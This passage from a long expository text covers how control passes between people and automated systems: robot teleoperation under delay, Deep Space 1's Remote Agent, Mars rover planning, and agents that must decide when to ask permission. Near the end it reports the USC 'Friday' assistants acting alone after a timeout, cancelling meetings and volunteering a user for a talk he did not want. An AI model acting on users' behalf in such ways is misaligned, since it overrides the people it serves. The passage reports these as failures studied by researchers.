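The robot also has to receive the corrected position of the valve, and it must register that the operator has taken over the arm, or it might start the next step while she is still adjusting the grip.

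The table is useful because it turns a division of work into a list of things to build. If the robot grips the valve using an old scan, the operator needs to see the scan's age. If nobody provides a way to check the grip, the robot may try to turn a valve it isn't holding, as the evaluators saw at the Finals. But the table won't cover a requirement the designers overlook, and a long task could need hundreds of entries.

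Several features of the interface from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) match such requirements. Colours showed when a joint was close to its limit. When the operator stepped through a recorded script, a transparent yellow model showed the next position of the robot's pelvis. She could also drag the end of a planned path to change where the robot would walk and the direction it would face, or adjust individual footsteps. According to IHMC, all of its scripts met the three requirements, so the operator could still see what the robot was about to do when an action was more automated.

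### The argument over levels of autonomy

Coactive design grew out of a broader objection to treating autonomy as the main quantity to adjust. In *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues had earlier criticised planners that turn a set of goals into a complete plan, with an interface for people added afterwards. They argued that people work alongside the machine throughout, so a plan always remains open to negotiation and revision, and designers should build the software for cooperation from the start.

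On this view, a level of autonomy leaves out the most important information. Two robots might both turn a valve after a single click, but one first shows the planned path of its hand and lets the operator correct the valve's position, while the other starts moving immediately. Any scale based on how much a robot does alone would rate them the same, although the first robot is much easier to help. Raising the level can even make cooperation harder if the more automatic version no longer shows its intermediate results.

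The Finals fit this argument fairly well, since previews were associated with success and autonomy by itself was not, but they are a weak test of it. According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot was either fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, and the leading Atlas teams divided the work in similar ways. With so little variation, a study might easily miss the effect of autonomy. IHMC's second place is also weak evidence for coactive design, because its operators had practised extensively and its rivals had different robots.

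The 3T group could reply that it never set one level of autonomy for the whole robot. TaskBoard users chose a setting for each step, and the checklist already gave them some of the observability and predictability that IHMC asked for. The objection is strong against systems with a single autonomy setting for the whole robot, but it mostly does not apply to a system like 3T.

The remaining disagreement is about where to begin. Bonasso's rule was to design for full autonomy and then relax it, whereas coactive design starts with how the person and the robot might help each other. For example, a valve-turning skill might convert camera images directly into arm movements, with no intermediate result that a person can inspect. It might work well alone, and a monitor could confirm that the valve had turned. But if the skill got the valve's position wrong by four centimetres, the operator could only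 let it fail or take over the arm. Designers who had planned for the operator's help would have made the position a separate result that she could correct.

3T's programmers could do this too, by giving the skill a separate input for the valve's position, but a robot can meet the requirement of full autonomy without that input. On the other hand, a designer who always counts on a person's help may neglect the robot's ability to work without it, which CHIMP needed when it lost contact at the wheel.

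IHMC treated the two aims as compatible. After the Finals, the team worked on making the Atlas's high-level behaviours more autonomous while keeping the coactive method. An experiment to determine which starting point produces better handovers would need comparable operators using the same robot with software designed each way. The Challenge could not provide this comparison because every team brought its own interface and training.

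## Robots commanded across seconds of delay: ROTEX and the space station experiments

A slow connection left operators at the DARPA Finals looking at old pictures, but in space, distance delays every picture and command, however fast the connection. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth waits at least 2.6 seconds to see the result of a command. Relays and processing add to this. Jetter and colleagues give a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds between Earth and the Moon, and a few hundred milliseconds for low Earth orbit.

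### Overshooting, then waiting

Suppose an operator on Earth moves a robot's hand on the Moon at 4 centimetres a second and tells it to stop when the picture shows it at the target. The picture is 1.3 seconds old, and her command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive, so the hand travels about 10 centimetres too far. When she steers it back, it overshoots on the other side.

A simple equation describes an operator who keeps correcting in proportion to the error she sees:

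dx/dt = −k x(t − d)

Here x is the distance between the hand and the target, d is the round-trip delay and k is the strength of her response. If k is 0.5 per second, she corrects an error of 10 centimetres by moving the hand at 5 centimetres a second. The error dies away only if k × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, k × d is 0.25 and the hand settles smoothly. With 2.6 seconds it is 1.3, and the hand swings back and forth before settling. With 6 seconds it is 3, and each swing is larger than the last.

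William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan found in the 1960s that people avoid these swings by moving and waiting. They make a short movement, stop until the picture catches up, and then make the next one. This keeps the hand stable but takes time, roughly

T = T₀ + N(r + d)

where T₀ is the time the task would take without delay, N is the number of moves and r is the operator's reaction time. For a task of ten moves that takes 30 seconds without delay, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the estimates are:

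| Round-trip delay | Added time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 s | 38 s |
| 2.6 s (the Moon, at the speed of light) | 29 s | 59 s |
| 6 s | 63 s | 93 s |

With a delay of 14 seconds, the top of Jetter and colleagues' range for the Moon, the same task would take almost three minutes. This estimate assumes the same number of moves, although an operator facing a long wait might plan each move more carefully and need fewer. A designer can save time by reducing the number of waits, as ROTEX did, or by moving the operator closer to the robot, which the space station experiments rehearsed.

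### ROTEX: a simulated arm on the ground and sensors in the gripper

ROTEX was a small robot arm that flew in 1993 on Spacelab, a laboratory in the space shuttle's cargo bay. Gerd Hirzinger's group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built it. Astronauts on board could control the arm, and operators in Germany could control it with a delay of about six seconds. The arm assembled a small truss, unplugged and replaced a connector, and caught a floating object.

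The ground operator used a predictive display that, like the Michigan group's phantom, let her steer a simulated arm without delay while the real arm followed a few seconds later. She had to wait for real pictures only when she wanted to check the work. If she checked twice during the ten-move task, the estimated completion time with a six-second delay would fall from 93 seconds to about 43.

ROTEX's gripper had sensors for distance, touch and force, and onboard control loops used them to correct for small errors in the simulation. The operator could bring the gripper close to the connector and leave the last few millimetres to these loops, which responded in a fraction of a second.

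The ground computer simulated both the arm and its sensor readings, so an operator could define a step by the readings the gripper should have at the end. The arm on Spacelab then adjusted its position until its real sensors matched those readings. In terms of the three layers, the skill layer was in orbit and the operator on the ground acted as the sequencer, issuing steps such as "align with the connector" instead of movements.

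The floating object required a different kind of prediction because it moved whether or not the arm did. An object drifting at 1 centimetre a second moves 6 centimetres during a six-second round-trip delay, so the hand has to go to where the object will be. That position is fairly easy to calculate in weightlessness, since an untouched object drifts in a nearly straight line.

ROTEX had the advantage of a small workspace that its designers knew in detail. On rough ground, a predictive display would be less accurate, and the on-board corrections would also fail if the error exceeded the sensors' range.

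### Moving the operator into orbit

An astronaut orbiting the Moon or Mars could command a robot on the surface with much less delay than an operator on Earth. Space agencies have rehearsed this by having crew on the International Space Station command robots on the ground.

In 2013, three astronauts operated NASA's K10 rover on simulated lunar terrain in California, where it unrolled strips of film to represent the antennas of a radio telescope. They could send the rover a sequence of tasks and monitor its progress, or command single movements. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut maintained all three of Endsley's levels of awareness more than 67 per cent of the time. That is a good result for people who were mostly supervising, but at least one level may have been missing for up to a third of the time. If the rover had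 needed help at such a moment, it would have had to wait while the astronaut caught up.

The European Space Agency (ESA) ran 12 experiments between 2011 and 2020 in a programme called METERON. In one of them, SUPVIS Justin, astronauts gave task commands to DLR's humanoid robot Rollin' Justin, which inspected, maintained and assembled equipment in Germany. DLR had also let astronauts control robots directly through a force-feedback joystick, in a separate mission called KONTUR-2. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) compares the radio links used in the two missions. KONTUR-2 had a direct link with little delay, but the station was in range for only 8 to 10 minutes at a time. SUPVIS Justin used relay satellites, which allowed sessions of almost any length but raised the round-trip delay to about 0.8 seconds.

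| Experiment | Round-trip delay | How astronauts commanded the robots |
|---|---|---|
| KONTUR-2 | Low | Direct control with force feedback |
| SUPVIS Justin | About 0.8 s | Task commands |
| ANALOG-1 (2019) | 0.8–1.2 s | Direct control with force feedback |
| Surface Avatar (2022–2025) | About 0.8 s | Either |

### Feeling a rock across a second of delay

*ANALOG-1 ISS* (Wormnes, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes ANALOG-1, the final METERON experiment. In November 2019, the astronaut Luca Parmitano drove ESA's Interact rover through a hangar in the Netherlands and collected rocks with its arm. He drove with a joystick and controlled the arm with a second device that he could move and turn in every direction. This device pushed back with the forces at the robot's gripper.

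Delayed force feedback can make a robot arm unstable even when the operator is careful. If the arm hits a rock, the force reaches the operator's hand almost a second later and pushes it back, which sends the arm a command she did not intend. The arm's response produces another late push, and the movements can grow.

Panzirsch, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring planet geology through force-feedback telemanipulation from orbit*, presented the control method that prevented this. It tracks energy, which is force multiplied by distance. Suppose an operator pushes with 5 newtons over 10 centimetres, putting in 0.5 joules. The arm meets a rock, and completing her movement would take 20 newtons over 5 centimetres, or 1 joule. The controller, working at the skill layer, slows the arm at once so that it doesn't put out the extra half joule. Space Daily's *Ground-based rover's touch shared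 with astronaut in space* explains that the astronaut feels the rock after the delay and can then decide to push harder.

Weightlessness caused another problem, because a device that pushes on an astronaut's hand also pushes the astronaut away. Parmitano held on to a fixed handle with an "enable" button, which he had to keep pressed for the arm to accept his commands. If the force feedback had made him lose his grip, the arm would have stopped accepting them.

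In 70 minutes, Parmitano drove about 150 metres, examined three sites and took two rocks from each, although he had not practised on that terrain. In a questionnaire afterwards, he rated his control of the rover, his ability to concentrate and the ease of finding information on the screen highly. These ratings are one astronaut's opinions of his own performance, and the rover drove on a smooth concrete floor along a route marked by cones.

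Parmitano made little use of features such as the chat window and the movable navigation camera, and he tended to wait for instructions from the ground instead of exploring with the arm. Wormnes and colleagues thought this was probably because of how the station operates. The geologists discussed which rock they wanted, then told a single contact person, who spoke to Parmitano. That conversation may well have taken more time than the signal delay. Wormnes and colleagues recommended letting the geologists talk directly to the astronaut and giving the astronaut more freedom to choose.

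In a further test on Mount Etna in 2022, the astronaut Thomas Reiter worked from the ground. According to Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon*, he could now place markers on a map for the rover to drive to by itself, and software could now detect and collect rocks. The team learned that more automation did not always reduce the astronaut's work. This may be because he had to check what the software had chosen.

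### Surface Avatar: one console for steering and delegating

DLR and ESA built Surface Avatar so that astronauts could use both task commands and direct control in the same session. Task commands save the astronaut effort, but a robot on another planet will meet situations its programmers did not foresee, and someone then has to take direct control. Lii, Schmaus and colleagues wrote in *Introduction to Surface Avatar* (2022) that the astronaut could adjust each robot's autonomy to suit the task and the astronaut's preference. The robots worked on a simulated Martian site at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich.

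In Bauer and colleagues' account of Rollin' Justin, the astronaut's screen shows the view from the robot's camera, with blue outlines where the robot's software has recorded the objects. If an outline lies beside a container instead of over it, she can see that the record is wrong before she gives a command, an error the TaskBoard's checklist could not reveal.

When she selects an object, the screen lists what Justin could do with it. To make this list, the software starts with every action in its database for the objects nearby, which can include picking up things that are much too heavy. It removes any action that is not on an approved list. A planner then counts how many steps Justin would need before it could begin each remaining action, and the software leaves out those that need too many steps or involve objects too far away. It does not calculate the arm's movements until she chooses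 an action, because doing so for the whole list would take too long. Some actions on the list therefore turn out to be impossible.

Under direct control, the astronaut can move Justin's head or drive its base with a joystick, or move its right arm with the force-feedback device. To drive, she steers a virtual Justin on the screen, and the real robot follows it. Like ROTEX's predictive display, this spares her from having to move and wait. She could still steer the virtual robot towards an obstacle outside the camera's narrow view, so Justin measures the distance to obstacles with four cameras in its base and slows down as it approaches them.

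### Taking over a hand that is holding something

Only one kind of command can be active at a time. While the astronaut is steering Justin, she can give it a task command at any time, which switches direct control off. But she can't switch back to steering until Justin has finished its current task, so if she sees the arm heading for the wrong container, she can't immediately steer it to the right one. The TaskBoard's "manual" setting, which stopped the current activity safely, seems better for a person who notices a mistake that the robot has not detected.

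Bauer and colleagues' first version also had a fault at handover. The astronaut opens and closes Justin's hand with a small gripper on the force-feedback device. Suppose Justin's hand is 70% closed around a sample tube, while the astronaut's gripper is only 20% closed. When she switched to direct control, Justin's hand would jump open to match her gripper and drop the tube, even though she had not moved it.

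The group changed the software to watch the difference between the two positions:

Δ = gripper position − hand position

The hand now stays still until Δ changes sign. In the example, Δ starts at −0.5, and the hand starts to follow her only once she has closed her gripper past 0.7. She doesn't have to guess how far Justin's hand is closed, and she can look at something else while she takes over.

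If Justin is already holding an object when she takes over the arm, the software also locks the hand, and she has to unlock it with a separate command before she can open it. The software uses the robot's record of the task to keep her from opening the hand by mistake. Most of the earlier systems had to keep the person's mistakes from corrupting that kind of record.

The record can still go out of date while she is steering. Justin finds objects by the printed markers attached to them, so its cameras can locate a marked container again after she has moved it. A loose rock without a marker would not appear in the record unless someone entered it.

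### What the astronauts steered and what they delegated

ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* lists six astronauts who took part between 2022 and 2025. In July 2023, Frank Rubio commanded three robots to take a seismometer from a lander and place it on the ground. The scenario included a stuck pin on the lander. *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team* (2023) reports that he mostly chose commands on the screen and took direct control when needed. DLR (2023) reports that he finished all his tasks within the two-hour session.

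Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the final session on 24 July 2025. ESA's four-legged robot Spot searched for sample containers and carried them to a transfer station by itself. When it failed to grasp one, it detected this and tried again without calling Kim. Spot waited for Justin to remove each container before looking for the next. ESA reports that Kim guided Justin with a mixture of direct control and ready-made commands. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) adds that the two robots collected several samples autonomously while he turned to other tasks, so he may have steered only part of the work.

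Kim then used the Interact rover's arm to clear a boulder from the entrance of a cave and set down Bert, a small four-legged robot. The team had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs. Kim advised Bert without controlling its legs himself. He had it try different ways of walking and rated them until it found one that worked on three legs. Inside the cave he chose to steer Bert with the joystick, watching through its camera.

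In this session, Kim let the robots search on their own for containers, which their software could find and handle, but he steered a robot himself through a place that nobody had mapped for it. He probably divided the work this way more because he could not steer Spot and Justin at the same time than because of the delay. By the move-and-wait estimate, a delay of 0.8 seconds adds only 11 seconds to a ten-move task. ESA's engineers had long wanted two robots to move at once, and they credited Spot's autonomy and new tools in the interface for making it possible.

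If the delay were longer, it would matter more to the choice. In a presentation, Leidner (2023) assigned direct control to delays below one second, supervised autonomy to delays above five seconds, and a mixture of the two to delays in between. By these limits, the station results apply to an astronaut orbiting close to the robots. An operator on Earth would have to rely much more on task commands to control a robot on the Moon, and would have little alternative with a robot on Mars, where the delay is minutes long.

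The astronauts completed all their assigned tasks in the six sessions that Bauer and colleagues cover, and Kim did so in the last one. This shows that the console works, but not which way of commanding a robot is better, because everyone succeeded. Bauer and colleagues left the full analysis of the command methods to a later paper and gave no figures for workload or awareness. Engineers were also standing by. ESA's *Marcus Wandt guides robot team* describes how the team fixed some technical problems during a 2024 session in which Wandt used Justin to lift a hinged handle. Engineers on Earth could not help a crew at Mars so quickly.

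In 2025, DLR tried a chatbot as a substitute for such help, built on a language model from the French company Mistral AI. It answered Kim's questions about the robots and the controls while he trained. A similar chatbot might have been useful in ANALOG-1, because Wormnes and colleagues found afterward that a feature requested in the debriefing already existed.

Designers may give astronauts direct control to make them feel involved or to build trust, as well as to deal with delay and workload. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, interviewed five people who work on space robots. One feared operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and wasting the propellant, but had still given astronauts a part in a system that did not need them, so that they would feel involved during a long mission. Another said a company let people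 abort an automatic operation to increase their trust in it, although an abort at the wrong time could have made the operation more dangerous.

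## Spacecraft and rovers commanded across minutes of delay: Deep Space 1 and Mars

The astronauts on the space station could steer robots on the ground because their commands arrived within about a second. Mars has no crew in orbit, so people command its rovers from Earth. Dorais and colleagues put the round trip for a radio signal at up to 40 minutes. In that time, a rover driving at 4 centimetres a second covers 96 metres, so it could be far past a hazard before a command to stop arrived. By the move-and-wait estimate, the ten-move task that takes 30 seconds without delay would take nearly seven hours.

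The signal's travel time may be only a small part of the wait. People on Earth can deal with a problem in time only if

A > d + c + h

Here A is the time before the problem does harm, d is the round-trip delay, c is the wait for radio contact and h is the time people need to understand the problem and prepare commands. Suppose the delay is 40 minutes, the next contact is 8 hours away and the team needs 6 hours. The response then takes 14 hours and 40 minutes, and the signal delay is less than 5 per cent of that. The team can take that long to choose which rock to study tomorrow, but if a wheel is sinking into sand, the rover's own control loops have to stop it because the team's commands would arrive too late.

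### Decisions made in advance

People on Earth can still influence the skill layer by deciding beforehand what it may do. Suppose scientists want a rover to reach a rock 60 metres away. The rover's drivers can send the rock's position as a goal and add waypoints that lead round a ridge. They can mark a patch of sand as a forbidden zone and set limits, such as a maximum tilt of 20 degrees. They can also make the sequence conditional, so that the rover photographs the rock if it arrives by two o'clock and otherwise stops and photographs its surroundings.

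A rover's software can plan the path between waypoints. NASA's Perseverance, which landed in 2021, uses pairs of camera pictures to map the ground ahead and choose a route around obstacles. Its drivers decide where it should go and which areas to avoid, and the software steers using pictures that nobody on Earth has seen yet.

JPL's telerobot arm also stopped when it reached a limit, but its operator was there to take over. A rover that stops in the morning may stand still until the next day's commands arrive. The conditional instruction lets it do something useful in the meantime.

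### The Remote Agent and its modes

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes the agent's planner, sequencer and diagnosis program, which ran on top of the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. That software served as the skill layer.

The team gave the planner goals such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours and spending an hour a day on navigation. The spacecraft navigated by photographing asteroids, so the planner got the targets from the navigation software, then scheduled the pictures and the turns needed to point the camera. The sequencer broke each task into commands. The diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out each device's state. It could infer that a valve was open, for example,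 even if the valve's own sensor showed it as closed.

When a command failed, the diagnosis program first suggested a repair, such as sending the command again or resetting the device. If the repairs failed too, the sequencer dropped the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan from the planner.

Before launch, Dorais and colleagues listed four ways to control the spacecraft:

1. People send a traditional sequence of commands.
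2. People send a conditional sequence, and the on-board software makes repairs as needed.
3. The Remote Agent follows a plan while also carrying out individual commands from the ground.
4. The Remote Agent makes and follows its own plans without help from the ground.

The flight report divides the planning work more finely, into six levels:

| Level | What people prepare | What the on-board planner does | What the on-board sequencer does |
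|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate commands | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | A command sequence | Nothing | Runs the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan | Nothing | Runs the plan |
| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | Confirms it and passes it on | Runs the plan |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | Completes it | Runs the plan |
| 6 | Goals only | Makes the plan | Runs the plan |

The six levels do not include a separate level for the third mode, in which people send commands while a plan is running. This mode proved important during the flight.

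Ground controllers could also take back control quickly. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely. All its messages to the flight software went through a separate program, which cut them off as soon as the experiment ended. This helped persuade the mission's managers to allow the test.

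### The stall on Deep Space 1

The team had meant to start with a 12-hour test at level 3, using a plan made on the ground, before letting the Remote Agent plan for itself. But they had only one week left, because an unrelated spacecraft fault had taken up the week before and the managers wanted the week after to prepare for an asteroid encounter. They skipped the short test and went straight to a two-day run with on-board planning.

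The run began on Monday 17 May. Almost at once, the team saw the planner searching for a plan differently from how it had in the ground rehearsal, but they did not yet know whether anything was wrong. The planner was working correctly, but the spacecraft had a different asteroid file from the one used in the rehearsal.

The planner produced a valid plan, and the team simulated a fault that stopped the camera from switching off. The Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using. The simulated fault was also a precaution, because the managers worried about the thermal effects of actually switching the camera off.

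Early on Tuesday, the sequencer stopped issuing commands while the ion engine was running. At about seven in the morning, the team realised that the sequencer had not turned the engine off as planned. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so they had time to investigate.

The Remote Agent sent back an average of only ten bits a second, but the data included a report on each activity and the state of each device. On the ground, a copy of the diagnosis program used the data to build a fuller picture. The team could see that the Remote Agent was still running and had not abandoned its plan. They could also rule out a single missing command.

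Rayman (1999) explains in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the team sent several commands to find out more before doing anything that might change the program's state. Some produced useful clues. A restart might have got the spacecraft working sooner but destroyed the evidence.

The team ended the run late that afternoon. A back-up command turned the engine off. The Remote Agent had issued this command when it started the engine, so the shutdown did not depend on the part that later failed.

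A signal took about 13.5 minutes to reach the spacecraft and return, so the team had time for up to 40 exchanges in the roughly nine hours between noticing the stall and ending the run. Their progress probably depended more on understanding the fault than on the signal delay.

### A known bug and an untested repair

By late Tuesday, the team had found the cause. Two parts of the sequencer were running at the same time, and each was waiting for a signal from the other. Such a deadlock can occur if one part checks for a signal and finds none, but the other part sends it just before the first starts waiting. The first part then misses the signal and waits forever. The programmers had left out the protection that would have kept the two parts from interfering with each other at that moment.

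In NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a member of the team says they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. Under the same conditions in flight, it was therefore unlikely to occur in more than about one in a thousand runs. But it appeared in the first run in space, so either the team was very unlucky or the timing on the spacecraft differed from the timing on the ground.

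The team quickly wrote a repair, but the managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They instead allowed a new six-hour run with the bug still in place. The team designed and tested this run overnight, in about ten hours, and prepared a procedure that would save most of the experiment if the program stalled again.

Leaving a known bug in place could be safer than repairing it, because a repair would change software that had already passed its tests, and nobody had time to repeat them all. In the months before the flight, the team's own review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes for similar reasons, including 6 of the last 10. When the board rejected a repair, it tried to keep the spacecraft out of the situation that would trigger the bug.

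The managers also thought the bug was unlikely to return during six hours because it had been so rare in ground tests. This was a weaker reason to go ahead than the back-up procedure, because those tests had failed to predict the first stall.

The deadlock did not return on Friday, but another fault appeared. A message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent. The Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up and was left with a wrong record of its state. This was a context registration problem that no person had caused. Unlike 3T's shuttle software, which received the current switch positions again after a gap in the data, the Remote Agent was not sent the lost information again. Bernard and colleagues note that refreshing the values periodically could have prevented the error. It did no harm, and the rest of the run went ahead.

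The team reported meeting all its objectives, which were mostly to show that the software could do certain things, such as make a new plan after a failure. The flight showed that it could, but 35 hours of control is little evidence of reliability, and each run had an unplanned fault. The clearest result for handovers is that the ground team could query a stalled program, stop it safely and give it new work three days later.

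### One planning day for a Mars rover

The Curiosity and Perseverance teams make a new plan for nearly every Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, describe how the teams base each daily plan on longer-term ones. A strategic plan sets milestones for the next two or three months, and another covers the next three to five Martian days. The teams work out the exact activities only for the next day.

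In an invented example, the latest data show that a rover stopped 8 metres short of its target rock because its wheels slipped too much. One group of scientists wants to drive the remaining distance, another wants to study the soil where the rover stands, and a third wants pictures of the sky at noon. Engineers simulate the options and find that the rover has enough energy for only two. After negotiation, the scientists choose the drive and the sky pictures.

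The rover's drivers then choose a route that avoids the loose soil, write the commands and test them in simulation. Other engineers check that the camera, motors and radio won't need too much power at once. Once everyone agrees on the plan, the team translates the remaining activities into commands and sends them to Mars. The rover carries them out while the team waits. If it stops half a metre too far to the left, the team finds out from the next data and corrects the error in the next plan.

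Control therefore passes to the rover when the team sends the plan, and the team makes its next decisions once the results arrive. A TaskBoard user could give consent before a single grasp, but a rover team has to approve a whole day's work at once. The team can inspect the plan before sending it, but can't pause for approval partway through without making the rover wait.

### How a scientist's intention gets lost

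Even a plan that runs perfectly can fail to give scientists what they wanted. Suppose a geologist asks for a picture of a rock at three in the afternoon, because low sunlight will bring out its layers. The engineers receive the request without the reason and reschedule the picture for noon, when the camera needs less heating. The rover takes a sharp picture in which the layers are hardly visible. Every command has succeeded, so neither the software nor the engineers have any sign of a problem.

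Chan and colleagues held ten interviews with people from the two rover missions. One interviewee said the team struggled with communication between scientists and engineers. Some people had the job of explaining each group's reasons and limits to the other. The missions did not create several of these roles until months after operations began, when it had become clear that they needed better coordination. Staff also changed between shifts, so someone had to remember why the team had made the previous day's choices.

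Scientists may not know everything they want the rover to do when planning starts. They begin with rough estimates of what it can reach and how much energy it will have, then work out their priorities as they compare possible plans. Chan and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a common assumption in research on automatic planners, that people can state their goals fully before planning begins.

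The Remote Agent had a similar difficulty. Bernard and colleagues describe writing its goals as a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. A planner like this could have kept the geologist's picture in the afternoon if someone had entered the required angle of sunlight. But the geologist would have had to mention that requirement, and a programmer would have needed a way to express it.

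For *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed Perseverance's team for five Martian days, about two years after operations began. They recorded conversations involving about 45 people and sorted 585 remarks and actions by purpose. About 39 per cent helped the team meet its deadline, for example by pointing out a constraint or narrowing the options, and about 23 per cent helped different groups understand one another.

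In the interviews, this second kind of work made up 40 per cent of the quotations. Part of the difference arises because the later study moved sensing the mood of the room and acknowledging opinions into a separate category. Without these, the interview figure would fall to just under 30 per cent. People may also bring up misunderstandings more in an interview than they deal with them on an ordinary day. Neither study counted how often the rover did something its scientists had not meant, so they show how much effort goes into conveying intentions but not how often that effort fails.

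More autonomy could make this harder. If a rover can drop or reorder activities on its own, the scientists need to tell it which results matter most under conditions they haven't seen yet. The geologist might prefer no picture to one taken at noon, while an engineer checking the rock's position would want any picture. The software could not determine from an ordinary command which of them had asked for the picture.

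### Reasons for keeping people in control

Delay prevents people on Earth from steering a Mars rover or approving each of its steps at a useful speed, but the plan can still be made either on Earth or on board. Deep Space 1 could have worked at any of the Remote Agent's six levels with the same 13.5-minute round trip. Its on-board planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to make a plan, several times the round-trip time. The planner's main advantage was not having to wait for a ground team to prepare detailed commands.

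In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams give a fuller account of their interviews with five people who work on space robots. One described a mission with a delay of an hour or more, where operations lasted only a few minutes and had to be automatic. By the inequality above, no ground team could have helped, however skilled. A slow radio link also favours decisions on board, because the spacecraft can't send enough data for people to decide quickly, while a slow on-board computer favours decisions on Earth.

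Engineers often keep more control than the delay requires because of the risk. One interviewee planned to rely heavily on people during a first mission, then use its data to develop more autonomy. The Remote Agent's team had planned to build confidence in a similar way, but the schedule changed.

The size of a possible loss can matter more than the average result. Suppose a rover has 500 driving days left. A strict tilt limit stops it needlessly on one day in ten, so it loses 50 days. A looser limit avoids these stops but adds a 1-in-5,000 chance each day of tipping the rover over for good. Over 500 days, this adds up to about a 10 per cent chance of losing the rover, but an expected loss of only about 25 days. The looser limit gives more driving time on average, but a manager with a single rover might reasonably choose the strict one.

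The interviewees disagreed about cost. One said that developing autonomy meant "spending $100 to save a nickel" but was sometimes necessary. Another expected it to pay off later, partly because a company otherwise has to train staff for work that seldom comes up. Whether it saves money depends largely on how often the software can be reused. The Remote Agent cost $8 million to develop and test. If adapting it to each new mission cost $500,000 and saved $1 million in operations, it would take 16 missions to recover the original cost. These savings are hypothetical, but they show why several interviewees thought autonomy wasn't worth developing for a single mission.

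Habit also affects the choice. One interviewee said that people in the industry are used to having someone in control and want to be able to take control back, even when this does nothing for safety. Bernard and colleagues found that on-board planning made mission operators more uncomfortable than the rest of the Remote Agent did. During the flight, however, the planner worked as intended and the stall came from the sequencer, a part they were more comfortable with. A preference for human control is easier to defend when someone can say what a person would notice or do that the software would not.

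Five interviews can't show how common these views are. Most of the interviewees were engineers who had moved into management, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Operators might give different reasons, since they have to work out what a silent spacecraft is doing.

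## Approval and takeover in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. Like a robot, it can stop to ask for permission, and its user can take over. It may also ask a question that nobody answers, a problem researchers encountered in 2000 with simpler office software.

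### Assistants that had to act without an answer

Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give presentations. Its hardest task was to determine whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually answer this more accurately than Friday, but asking her could leave her colleagues waiting in the meeting room until she replied.

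Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version learned from users' past choices when to ask and when to decide for itself. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely. The group then added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided alone. This worked better on the whole, but led to some bad mistakes:

- One assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
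- Another ran out of time and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Scerri and colleagues blamed the rigid choice between handing over a decision and making it. They replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of moves planned in advance. An assistant might ask the user, postpone the meeting to give her more time, ask again, and only then decide for itself. Unlike Carnegie Mellon's expected-time rule, which chose who should make the next attempt, these strategies also accounted for the chance that the chosen person would never reply.

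The expected value of asking someone and waiting for the answer is

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. If the assistant later takes the decision back, its own decision quality replaces the user's from that moment. A postponement causes a fixed loss but reduces the loss from later waiting.

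In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 100 points and the assistant's guess is worth 60. The user has an even chance of answering in any five-minute period. Her colleagues are already in the room, so waiting loses 6 points in the first five minutes, 12 in the next five, and keeps doubling. Each period also brings an even chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 20 on average. The assistant should therefore wait up to ten minutes and then act on its guess, because the next five minutes would lose 24 points.

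| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 60 |
| Ask, wait up to 5 minutes, then decide | 74 |
| Ask, wait up to 10 minutes, then decide | 78 |
| Ask, wait up to 15 minutes, then decide | 77 |
| Ask, wait up to 30 minutes, then decide | 63 |
| Ask, wait up to 10 minutes, postpone, wait up to 10 more, then decide | 80 |

In the last row, postponing the meeting annoys the colleagues, which subtracts 10 points, but lets them go back to work. The next ten minutes of waiting then subtract 6 and 12 points again instead of 24 and 48. A second postponement would gain 18 points before its own penalty, so if it annoyed people twice as much and the penalty were 20, the assistant should decide instead.

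The example also shows why a single time limit failed. If a wrong guess could cancel a meeting with a director, the assistant's guess might be worth only 20 points. Waiting another five minutes would then be worth 40 points, and the assistant should wait for 15 minutes. If the penalty for waiting stayed at 6 points for every five minutes, it should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues derive this more generally for when the penalty doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays the same.

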